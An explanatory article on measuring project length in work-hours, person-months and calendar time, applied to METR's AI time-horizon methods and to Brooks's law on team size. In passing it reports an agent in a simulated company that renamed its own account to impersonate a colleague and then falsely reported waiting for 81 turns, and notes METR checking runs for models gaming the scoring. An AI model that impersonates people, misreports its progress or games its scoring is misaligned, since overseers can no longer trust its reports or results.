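# Person-hours, team size and calendar time in measuring how long human projects take

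## Work-hours, person-months and calendar time

People usually state the length of a project in hours worked, in months of labour summed across the team, or in calendar months from start to finish. The choice hardly matters for a small job, such as a letter that one person writes in an hour, but it matters a great deal for a large one. A laboratory can truthfully describe the same research as a ten-month project, nearly three years of work, or several thousand hours, and someone given only one of these figures cannot work out the other two.

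The subject belongs to project management and cost estimation. It has also become important in artificial intelligence (AI), because researchers now describe AI systems by the length of the human tasks the systems can complete, and some proposed AI safety rules use the same terms.

### The three measures

Focused work-hours are the hours a person spends working on a project, excluding breaks, other duties and waiting. They are the natural measure for one person doing one task, and they suit controlled studies. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, gave each participant eight hours of "active human time" to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model (training an existing model further), with help from one of two AI models. People working with the stronger model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 active hours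 to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Neither figure depends on whether a participant spread the hours over a day or a week.

The University of Ottawa's *person-month* entry, part of a software-engineering glossary, defines the unit as the work that one person does in a month, working full time. A team's total is the number of people multiplied by the months they worked. Managers like the unit because it is easy to convert into money. The University of Ottawa's *effort* entry gives the cost of a project as the person-months multiplied by the average monthly cost of employing an engineer. But the total doesn't show how many people worked on the project or for how long. Four people for eight months, eight people for four months and one person for 32 months all come to 32 person-months. These arrangements may not be interchangeable in practice, and the best-known reason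 for doubt is Brooks's law, the observation that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

Calendar time is the time from the start of a project to its end, including nights, weekends and waiting. *Best Practice 4*, a chapter of scheduling guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, distinguishes duration from effort with an example. If two painters work full time on a job for two eight-hour days, the duration is two days and the effort is 32 hours.

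Schedulers usually count duration in working days. A job that runs from Thursday to the following Tuesday lasts four days for an office with a five-day week, although it covers six calendar days. A crew that started the same day and worked through the weekend would finish the same four days of work on Sunday.

### An example project

Suppose four specialists work full time on a project for eight months, then send the result out for review and wait two months for approval.

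The four specialists worked eight months each, for a total of 32 person-months. At 167 hours per month, a convention METR uses, that is about 5,340 work-hours, or about 1,340 per specialist. The project took ten months of calendar time.

Team size and waiting affect these figures in opposite ways. During the first eight months, the team put in four person-months of labour per calendar month. The two-month review then lengthened the project without adding labour, assuming the specialists had moved on to other jobs. Overall, the project used 3.2 person-months per calendar month, but there is no reason to think this ratio is typical. If the review had lasted a year, the project would have taken twenty months with the same labour. If one specialist had done everything at the same pace, with no efficiency lost or gained by working alone, the project would have taken 34 calendar months and still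 used 32 person-months. A botanist who spends one month planting and measuring, and eleven months waiting for seedlings to grow, has a project of one person-month and twelve calendar months.

The labour figure depends on which hours are counted. If the employer keeps the four specialists assigned to the project during the review, with little to do, the accounts will show 40 person-months instead of 32, although nobody did any more work. Neither total includes the reviewers' hours.

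GAO advises planners that only about 60 to 80 percent of an eight-hour workday is productive, with the rest going to meetings, e-mail, phone calls and chat. This is a rule of thumb rather than a measurement, and the share must vary a good deal between workplaces. If it holds in the example, the 5,340 hours at work include roughly 3,200 to 4,300 hours of focused work.

### Converting between hours, months and years

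A calendar month contains about 730 hours, a twelfth of the 8,760 in a year. A full-time worker works about 167 of them, based on a work-year of 2,000 hours (fifty weeks of forty hours) divided by twelve. A calendar month therefore has more than four times as many hours as a work-month, and anyone who converts "one month" into hours has to choose between the two.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) forecast when AI systems will be able to do one-month tasks. They counted a month as 167 working hours because humans cannot work around the clock. They also divided a Google engineer's annual salary by the 2,000-hour working year to get an hourly cost of $143.61, which they compared with the cost of running an AI system.

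The number of hours in a person-month varies by source. Softstar Systems, which sells software based on the cost-estimation model COCOMO, says a person-month in standard COCOMO is 152 hours, but that an organisation's own definition may differ by 10 to 20 percent. The figures differ mostly because of holidays and leave. According to OSLC, a project that writes common specifications for software-development tools, Microsoft Project uses an average of about 21.67 working days a month (52 five-day weeks divided by twelve), while the estimating program SEER-SEM uses 19. With eight-hour days, these come to about 173 and 152 hours.

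For the four specialists, the choice among these conventions moves the total from about 4,860 hours to about 5,550. That is an irritating difference for an accountant and a small one for most other purposes. Mistaking one kind of month for another does far more damage, as the same project shows when someone writes it out in each unit:

| Way of stating the example project | Figure | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
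| Team's total | 32 person-months | 4 people × 8 months |
| Work-hours | about 5,340 | 32 × 167 |
| Work-years | about 2.7 | 5,340 ÷ 2,000 |
| Focused work-hours, by GAO's rule of thumb | about 3,200 to 4,300 | 60 to 80% of 5,340 |
| Calendar time | 10 months | 8 months of work + 2 of review |
| Clock hours from start to end | about 7,300 | 10 × 730 |

If a task needs 167 focused hours, an office worker with GAO's productive day will not finish it in a month. At 60 to 80 percent of a forty-hour week, the task takes five to seven weeks, even with no waiting and no other projects.

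### Time horizon and agent running time

An AI system's time horizon is the working time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines a system's time horizon using *p*(*t*), the probability that the system solves a task from a given collection that takes a human time *t*. Nguyen and Fithian assume that this probability falls steadily as *t* grows. The horizon at success rate *q* is the value of *t* at which *p*(*t*) equals *q*. For GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, the 50% horizon is about four minutes. The human times come mainly from METR, which pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them.

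That definition does not include the system's own speed, and Nguyen and Fithian note that they ignore how long the AI systems take. Agent running time, the clock time that an AI agent (a system that takes a series of actions by itself) spends on a task, is a different quantity measured in the same units. People often confuse the two, and METR addresses the confusion in the first frequently asked question on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its estimates. METR's answer is that the horizon measures how difficult a task is. On tasks that they complete successfully, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they write code faster and partly because they take fewer steps and have less to look up. An agent with a two-hour horizon may therefore need only a fraction of two hours for a two-hour task. In METR (2026), a January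 note on the limits of the measure, Thomas Kwa describes the horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that a system can replace at a 50% success rate. "Serial" refers to one worker's hours laid end to end, and nobody has yet observed that number for a project like that of the four specialists.

People can also make the opposite mistake and take a long run as evidence of a long horizon. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied, and much of that time was due to the error. The paper also notes that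 repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a bad agent may run longer than a good one on the same job.

Calendar time is a separate measure even for work that machines mostly do. When METR evaluates a new model, it launches about a thousand separate runs, which in theory finish in about a day. But staff have to restart broken runs, repair faulty tasks and check for cases where the model gamed the scoring, so the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

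### Why a safety threshold might use human project time

A dangerous-autonomy threshold is a level of independent AI capability at which a developer or regulator says that stronger safeguards are needed. Human project time is an attractive way to state that level. Nobody can list every dangerous thing a capable system might do, but a length of time covers many kinds of work and makes sense to people who have never seen a benchmark. Kwa and colleagues chose one month for their forecast partly for this sort of reason. They cite the AI researcher Richard Ngo's argument that a system able to outdo most knowledgeable people who have a month's working hours for a task would also exceed humans at writing large software applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries, and they could not rule out that a system capable of one-month tasks would be able to cause catastrophic harm.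 But a rule that applied to any system able to complete "projects that take human experts ten months" would be ambiguous. One expert works 1,670 hours in ten months, the four specialists put about 5,340 hours into their ten-month project, and a botanist's project could last ten months but involve only a few weeks of work. The first two figures differ by a factor of 3.2. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and at that rate a system would need about a year to get from the lower figure to the higher one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a four-month doubling time, which would shorten this to less than seven months. Two officials who agreed on the rule's wording could therefore disagree by most of a year about when it begins to apply.

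## How one expert's working time is measured

The most direct way to find out how many focused hours a job takes is to pay someone to do it and time them. METR has done this hundreds of times to rate the tasks it uses to measure time horizons. This is cheap for a ten-minute job but very expensive for a ten-month one, so the longer the task, the more likely its time is estimated rather than recorded.

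### The people and the clock

METR calls the people it times baseliners. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended a university ranked in the world's top 100. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts at three sets of tasks, 2,529 hours of work in all.

The largest set, HCAST, supplied 97 tasks that take a person between a minute (looking up a fact on Wikipedia) and 30 hours. METR hires outside contractors as baseliners for these tasks. They work in the same software environment as the AI agents, generally with the same instructions, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. It pays bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners. METR records their screens and audio so that staff can check for cheating, and discards attempts in which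 someone used a forbidden AI tool.

For RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering problems, METR fixed the working time at eight hours instead of measuring it, and told people to get the best score they could. Each task therefore counts as eight hours long, and an AI system passes if it reaches the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours. Participants could use AI tools, which may have made the pass mark too high.

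The remaining 66 tasks take a person between one and thirty seconds. In one, the person picks which of four files is most likely to contain a password. METR's own employees did these tasks on a purpose-built web page that starts timing after the general instructions and stops at the answer. The ordinary set-up adds from a few seconds to tens of seconds, which is longer than a two-second task itself.

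The recorded time includes more than work on the problem itself. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 of the recordings and found that on tasks of five to fifteen minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Participants also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had once known, such as how to forward a network port. Reading instructions and working out how to submit take roughly the same time on any task, so they inflate the measured length of short tasks proportionally far more than that of long ones.

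METR's public page on time horizons explains who the baseliners are and how METR averages their times, but gives no rule on whether the clock stops for lunch or while a program runs. This hardly matters for a one-hour bug fix, but it could matter a good deal for RE-Bench, where several tasks involve training small models. Someone who sits idle for three hours of an eight-hour attempt while a model trains has done five hours of focused work, though the task still counts as eight. METR was more explicit in its later study of AI help on a research task, which budgeted "active human time".

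### From recorded times to a time horizon

METR discards failed attempts, which left 286 usable times from about 460 attempts on the HCAST tasks. It then combines the successful times for each task with a geometric mean, which for two people means multiplying their times and taking the square root. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because the times have a long tail of slow finishers, and because it predicts AI success better than the ordinary average does.

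Next, an AI system attempts every task several times (about eight in the 2025 paper), and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits this curve to the results:

*p* = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the chance that the system succeeds at a task, and *t* is the task's human time. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. The fit gives *h* and *β* for each system. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half for any *β*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The value of *β* sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer.

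Suppose a system has a time horizon of two hours at 50% success. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon at 80% success is four to six times shorter, and a ratio of five corresponds to a *β* of about 0.86 with natural logarithms. The curve then gives the system an 80% chance of success on a 24-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and about 23% on an eight-hour task.

METR's current suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of up to 20 similar tasks each, according to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A system that can solve one crossword task can probably solve another, so METR gives tasks from large families less weight.

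A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average across tasks, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Every human time used to fit the curve comes from one person working alone on a self-contained job, so Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, can call the horizon an amount of "serial human labor".

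The formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian checked this in October 2026 with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log *t* with a flexible curve, shared by all the systems, that could never turn downward. In a second version, they also gave each task its own hidden difficulty, scattered around the curve, using the statistics that underlie standardised school tests. The curve was nearly flat between two and thirty minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold step.

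Both versions predicted held-out results better than a straight-line fit on all twelve measures that Nguyen and Fithian used. The improvement came mostly from systems of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the correction has little effect on estimates for current models. Nguyen and Fithian also take METR's human times as given, so their better curve would not correct any errors in those times.

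### What moves the figure

Measured working time depends most on who does the task. Kwa and colleagues took five real issues from one of METR's own code repositories and gave them to both the code's maintainers and outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, and both solutions were usable without changes. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes. Five issues is a tiny sample, but the gap is easy to explain because maintainers already know where to look. The AI systems' results on these issues fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours.

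This affects any comparison with the four specialists, who knew their project when they worked their 5,340 hours. A newcomer would need more hours, though probably far fewer than 18 times as many. That ratio comes from jobs of a few minutes, where most of the work is getting familiar with the project, and a newcomer would become familiar with it over eight months.

The other choices have smaller effects. In his January note for METR, Kwa estimates that using an ordinary average would raise the human times by about 25%, and adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's baseliners. Dropping failed attempts lowers the human times, because someone who gives up after six hours would probably need longer than that to finish the task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, put the failed attempts back in and found that horizons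 rose by 28% to 47%. A two-hour horizon would then become between 2 hours 34 minutes and 2 hours 56 minutes.

ErnestScribbler also tested what would happen if METR's baseliners as a group were faster or slower than assumed, by as much as individual baseliners typically differ from one another. Horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a ten-hour horizon could really be anywhere from a little over four hours to 23 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, as expected, because multiplying every task length by the same factor shifts all the AI systems together and leaves the slope of the trend unchanged. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger baseliners, the long tasks would look too short. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

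Kwa and colleagues defend the filter because estimating how success rises with time spent would take far more attempts per task than they could collect, and because many people failed for reasons that do not apply to AI systems, such as lacking the right expertise or getting bored. METR's pay scheme contributed to these failures by making it worthwhile to guess quickly or to quit a hard task for an easier one. They concede that the filter probably makes the longest tasks look too short, since baseliners often failed more than half the time on those.

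Some critics would use the baseliners' failed attempts instead of discarding them. When Kwa and colleagues applied their formula to the baseliners, the human "time horizon" came out at about an hour and a half, although METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on a discussion forum, argues that AI systems should be compared with this human record, despite its flaws, instead of with a fixed 50% success rate at every task length. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so a fixed rate may hold AI systems to a higher standard than people. Using the human comparison, the post estimates that AI systems will reach human-level performance in roughly 2026 or 2027, with a lot of uncertainty.

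METR reasonably objects that its baseliners had poor incentives on long tasks, so their failure rate is weak evidence of what people can do. In the discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a defender of the critics' method calculates that if well-paid people did about twice as well as METR's baseliners on the longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, would drop from billions of minutes to 35.9 minutes. The estimated date of human-level performance would move only from early to late 2026. The measure is too sensitive to this assumption to be useful for rating a single model, and fixing that would require better-paid baseliners on long tasks.

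### Where estimates replace recordings

METR has the fewest recorded human times for long tasks. In the 2025 paper, 148 of 169 tasks had human times, and researchers estimated the other 21, partly from looser trial runs by testers and partly from similar tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but the number of these that a person had been timed on fell from six to five. Across the whole suite, Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of tasks that have an expert's estimate instead of a recorded time.

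The reason is mostly cost. METR typically collects about four attempts per task, and half or more may fail. Four attempts at a 16-hour task take up to 64 hours, which would cost about $9,200 at the hourly cost of a Google engineer that Kwa and colleagues used elsewhere in their paper. Four attempts at a 167-hour task would cost about $96,000. A single attempt at the four specialists' project would take more than twice as many hours as all the baselines in the 2025 paper combined.

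The larger suite narrowed the error bars. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of METR's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR's intervals treat each task's length as known, and allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens them by 14%, according to ErnestScribbler. Kwa isn't very worried about random errors in those times, because the suite's task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. He is more worried that METR could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025 if it consistently misjudges the length of its long tasks, a point his colleague Tom Cunningham raised.

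As models improved, METR also ran short of tasks they could not do. To estimate the task length at which a system's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the system often fails. When the system passes nearly everything, the estimate has to be extrapolated beyond the data. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a central estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart in May 2026, it included a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite.

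That warning applies to the Time Horizon 1.1 suite. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. Its full title also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. The longer tasks should include some that the strongest models fail. If their lengths are estimates, though, the top of the scale still depends on someone's judgment of how long a person would need. Nguyen and Fithian caution that the nearly linear relation between human time and AI difficulty, which holds for most of the range up to 30 hours, need not continue beyond it. This caution applies whether the hours are measured or estimated.

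### A project of weeks

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, tests AI on much bigger jobs. In each task, a system must rebuild an entire existing program without seeing its source code. The new version must produce exactly the same output as the original on a set of tests, some of which the system never sees. The 25 target programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography, compression and bioinformatics. The system works in a sealed environment with no internet access. It gets a large budget because Epoch thinks benchmarks that allow a few dollars per attempt cannot show what a system could do on a job that takes weeks.

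One program to be rebuilt is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 did it in 14 hours for $251. Its best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing on one rarely used command for editing dates. The job was therefore strictly incomplete, but Epoch regards it as near perfect.

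The 14 hours for gotree is the agent's measured running time, while the 2 to 17 weeks is an estimate for a person who never did the work. At forty hours a week, that estimate is 80 to 680 hours. The upper figure is eight and a half times the lower, and METR's 167-hour month lies between them.

Another run, on one of the largest programs, lasted 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. The leaderboard now limits each attempt to seven days and 10 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), which would cut such a run short.

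Epoch warns that the models may have seen the target programs during training, since all of them are open source. It screened for memorised code and found that AI systems rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch takes this as evidence that memorisation did not drive the results, but does not rule out that it helped. I would worry as much about the kind of work being tested.

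Someone rebuilding a program, as in MirrorCode, doesn't have to decide what it should do and can settle any question about correct behavior by checking the original. An engineer writing a toolkit of the same size from scratch would spend many hours working out both.

### Language models as estimators

Some researchers now use AI models to estimate human working time. Epoch AI did this for 7,524 merged pull requests (finished packages of code changes) in the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a description of each change and a sample of the code. Each model estimated how many hours an experienced engineer, working alone and without AI, would need to produce the change. Epoch used the middle of the three estimates.

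Its instructions answer the question METR's public page leaves open. The models must count only hands-on engineering time, not meetings, code review delays or waiting for automated tests. This comes close to defining focused work-hours.

The three models' estimates were closely correlated, at 0.95 to 0.98, but differed in size. On the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. METR, which devised the method, found that its model-made estimates fell within a factor of two to three of human estimates, so an estimate of 24 hours could correspond to a human estimate of anywhere from 8 to 72. This check compared estimates with other estimates, not with measured time. Epoch also points out that the result does not carry over directly to Codex, because METR's models were given full transcripts of the work, while Epoch's were given only the finished changes. On a sample of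 20 pull requests, giving the models more time to reason or access to all the code barely changed the estimates, so the error probably does not come from too little reasoning time or missing files.

Epoch tells its models to picture an engineer who already knows the code, whereas METR's baseliners are new to it. Since maintainers tend to work faster than contractors, a four-hour task in Epoch's data may be considerably larger than one in METR's.

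Time horizons can look plausible even when they are built on a model's estimates of human hours. *WeirdML time horizons* uses such estimates on a different set of tasks and finds a doubling time of about five months, against METR's original seven. Its author is unsure how much of one pattern in the data comes from the estimates. The similar doubling time is weak evidence that the hours are right, since ErnestScribbler's tests show that the doubling time changes little even when the hours contain large errors.

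### One person, several agents

For each of 41 core Codex contributors, Epoch added up the estimated hours that each day's work would have taken without AI. The total exceeded 24 hours on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

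Days like these also make it hard to say how long a person spent on any one task. Suppose an engineer starts three agents on three tasks at nine in the morning, moves between them without a break, and finishes all three at five. The engineer has worked eight focused hours. Each task took eight hours from start to finish, for a total of 24. Splitting the focused hours equally gives each task 2 hours 40 minutes. A screen recording might show five hours of attention on the first task, two on the second and one on the third, but someone would still have to decide which task to assign the minutes lost in switching.

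Waiting causes the same problem, because the engineer checks the second agent's code while the first agent runs. The same ten minutes are then waiting time for one task and working time for another. An observer timing a single task can stop the clock whenever the person is idle. Someone handling three tasks is seldom idle, so timing the whole day gives little information about each task.

To use time horizons to estimate how much AI speeds up work, Kwa writes in his note, researchers would have to record the time a person spends writing prompts, waiting for the model, checking its output and writing code by hand. He expects this to require screen recordings or detailed logs from the programmer's editor.

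## Brooks's law and the evidence on team size

METR times people who work alone, but large projects have teams, and a total in person-months treats people and months as interchangeable. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers and then the design of their operating system, thought this assumption was false and blamed it for many late projects. He made the argument in *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1974), a magazine extract from his book of the same name. "Man-month" is the older word for person-month. The argument rests on four premises.

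### Brooks's argument

People and months are interchangeable only when a job can be divided among workers who don't need to talk to one another. For example, ten people can pick as much cotton in one month as one person can in ten months.

Some steps also have to wait for others. Bearing a child takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned, and in software nobody can test the whole system until its parts exist. Brooks's rule of thumb gave a third of a schedule to planning, a sixth to writing code and half to testing. Writing code, the smallest part, is easier to divide among people than testing.

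Newcomers need training in the technology, the goals and the plan of work. Each has to learn these individually, so the total training effort grows in proportion to the number of newcomers, and someone who already knows the project has to stop work to teach them. Brooks cites an estimate by V. S. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large project can add about 30% to its staff in a year without noticeable strain.

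The last premise concerns communication. If every worker must coordinate with every other, a team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 coordinating pairs, because each person has *n* − 1 colleagues and *n*(*n* − 1) counts each pair twice. Two people make one pair, four make six and eight make 28. Meetings of three or more people add to the coordination work.

Brooks did not put a price on a pair. Suppose that each pair uses up a tenth of a person-month every month, so that each person gives 5% of their time to each colleague. A job that needs 32 person-months of productive work would then go like this:

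| Team | Pairs | Productive person-months per month | Months to finish | Person-months paid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 32 | 32 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.4 | 9.4 | 38 |
| 8 | 28 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 49 |
| 10 | 45 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 58 |
| 11 | 55 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 64 |
| 15 | 105 | 4.5 | 7.1 | 107 |

Total person-hours rise with every person added. The finishing date gets earlier with each person up to the tenth, does not change with the eleventh, and gets later with each one after that. If each pair of people needed less time to coordinate, the turning point would come at a larger team size.

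The premise is weakest in assuming that every pair of people on a team communicates, which real teams do not do. Three hundred people make 44,850 pairs, and a project in which all of them had to confer would have no time for other work. In *Reassessing Brooks' Law for the Free Software Community*, Capiluppi and Adams (2009) studied how KDE, a large free-software project, coped. They took its change history for 262 successive fortnights from April 1997 and linked any two developers who had worked on the same file, with stronger links between pairs who shared more files. They then averaged the strength of the paths between developers and called this measure compaction.

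Compaction was high when KDE had fewer than ten active developers. It was about half as high when the project had between 50 and 230, which Capiluppi and Adams attribute to good management and regular division into teams. Above 250 developers it rose again, at times to six times the early level, perhaps because some people worked across several teams. This rise is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that 300 developers need only as much communication as ten did. They also infer that Brooks's law holds among a project's core developers, but their data cannot show this. They measured neither output nor delivery dates, and they used shared files as a rough stand-in for conversation, leaving out e-mail, chat and bug reports. KDE does show that a project can grow considerably without every pair of members working together.

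### The example, worked through

Brooks illustrates the argument with a job estimated at 12 person-months. Three people have four months to do it, with a milestone at the end of each month. They reach the first milestone a month late, which leaves two months before the deadline.

The manager may decide that only the first stage was underestimated. Nine person-months of work remain, which would take four and a half people two months, so the manager adds two people to the three. Training them takes a month and occupies one of the original three, while the other two complete two person-months of work. At the end of the third month, the five trained people have one month to do the remaining seven person-months of work.

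Five people can do seven person-months of work in 1.4 months, so they finish 4.4 months after the start and miss the deadline. The original three alone would have needed three more months for the remaining nine person-months and finished at month five. On these numbers, the extra people bring delivery forward by more than two weeks.

Brooks nevertheless says that the product comes out just as late as if no one had joined, and the caption to his chart mistakenly attributes this to training alone. His main text also counts the work lost when a job divided three ways is redivided five ways, and longer testing. These would have to add three person-months to the remaining seven for the five people to finish at month five. Brooks says only that "substantially more than 7" remain. Three extra person-months is possible for a job redivided halfway through, but it is a large addition, and the project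 would need even more extra work to finish later than month five.

The effect on cost is much clearer. The original three would use 15 person-months in all. With two more people, the total is 18 if training is the only overhead, and 21 if the project finishes at month five. In the second case, the customer pays for 40% more labour than with the original team and gets the product on the same day.

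Brooks leaves a harder case as an exercise. The whole job needs twice the estimated effort, so 18 person-months remain at the end of month two, and the manager adds six people. If one person trains all six for a month while two carry on, 16 person-months remain at the end of month three, and nine people can finish them at about month 4.8. The original three would take until month eight. The enlarged team would lose its advantage only if reorganising and testing took about 29 extra person-months, nearly twice the 16 that remained after training.

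Brooks had no doubt that the original three people would still finish sooner. He was describing a manager who adds more people every time a date slips, and repeated rounds of training could indeed use up the schedule. If the manager adds people only once, Brooks's conclusion also requires that the job have too few independent parts to occupy nine people, which may well be true of a job planned for three.

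### What the law covers

Brooks's law is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks introduces it as an outrageous oversimplification. It applies only to adding people to a project that is already late, so it can't be used to predict whether a project that starts with eight people will take longer than one that starts with four.

People often cite the law for the broader claim that larger teams produce less per person, but a team can be less productive per person and still finish sooner. If eight people produce 50% more than four, each of them produces a quarter less, but the eight finish first. In the table above, output per person falls from the second person onward, while the finishing date gets later only when the team grows beyond eleven.

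Brooks also argued that the number of months a project needs depends on the steps that must be done in sequence, and the number of people it can use depends on how many independent parts it has. He concluded that a manager can plan with fewer people and more months, but can't make a workable schedule with more people and fewer months. His conclusion is too strong as a general rule, since a project may well start with fewer people than it has independent parts.

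### Objections to the law

Steve McConnell, a software consultant who had often repeated the law, objects in *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (1999) that nobody knows when a late project would have finished without the added people. He describes a project scheduled for twelve months whose manager adds two people in month eleven and moves the release to month fourteen. The team releases the software in month sixteen, with features missing, and blames the newcomers. But month fourteen was a guess, and McConnell cites a Standish Group survey in which the average business-systems project overran its schedule by 120%. At that rate, a twelve-month project would take more than two years, so the two extra people may have saved several months.

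The law can also apply only near the end of a project. Adding two people in the second month of a twelve-month project is ordinary staffing, and NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory recommended starting with a small senior group and enlarging it once most of the early design was done. But managers seldom know how close a project is to finishing. McConnell remarks that most project teams think they are 90% done for the last half of the project. A team that expects to finish in three weeks but actually takes six months turns away help it could have used.

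McConnell also thinks Brooks's training figure is absurd, because three people could hardly do enough work in two months to need a month to explain it. He offers no measurements of training time, so this is one practitioner's judgment against another's. His case doesn't depend on this judgment, because training causes no delay in the example even when it takes a full month. McConnell accepts that every project eventually reaches a point where adding people does harm, but he puts that point later than Brooks does and thinks it can be predicted on a well-run project.

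A column in Communications of the ACM also accepts that if a job needs three developers for a year, no manager can hire 36 people and finish it in a month. But it argues that this does not mean a fourth developer would slow the three down.

None of these arguments rests on a comparison of the same late project with and without extra people. No company is likely to pay for that experiment, but a simulation can imitate it. System dynamics models simulate how quantities such as trained staff, morale and remaining work affect one another over time. Abdel-Hamid (1989) used one in *The dynamics of software project staffing* to simulate the staffing of a real software project and test how far people and months were interchangeable on it. Pei Hsia, Chih-tung Hsu and David Kung applied the same method to Brooks's law in 1999. In their simulations, adding people to a late project always raised its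 cost, but delayed it only when enough of the tasks had to be done in sequence.

*A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation* (Abdel-Hamid, 1989) used a simulation to vary how fast staff leave, how fast the project replaces them and how fast the replacements become useful. Together these could raise a project's cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60 percent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including how long training takes, which Brooks and McConnell disagree about.

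QSM, which sells tools for estimating software projects and so has a commercial interest in showing that managers misjudge staffing, compared projects in its own database. Among large information-technology projects, those with very big teams did not take notably longer than average. Heavy staffing saved a little time on smaller projects, but the saving disappeared at about 100,000 lines of code. The big teams cost about three times the average for a system of 50,000 lines and almost eight times for a million lines, and they delivered more defects.

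This pattern of much higher cost for little change in delivery date matches the simulations. But QSM compared large teams with average ones and did not track when people joined. Some projects may have had large teams because they were already in trouble, in which case the staffing did not cause all of the extra cost.

### Output per head in open-source projects

Researchers looking for harder data have turned to open-source software, whose public records show who changed what and when. Studies of these projects have produced conflicting results on output per person. They don't address lateness, because the projects rarely have delivery dates.

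Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?*, studied 164 projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. They cut each project's history into five-day windows and compared the number of commits (saved batches of changes) in a window with the number of people who made them. Their formula is

*R* ∼ *c*^*β*

where *R* is output, *c* is the number of active developers and *β* shows how output grows with the team. A *β* of 1 means that twice the people produce twice the output. The average was about 4/3, so that doubling the team multiplied output by about 2.5, a gain of roughly a quarter per head. The gain was largest in small projects and faded above 30 to 40 developers.

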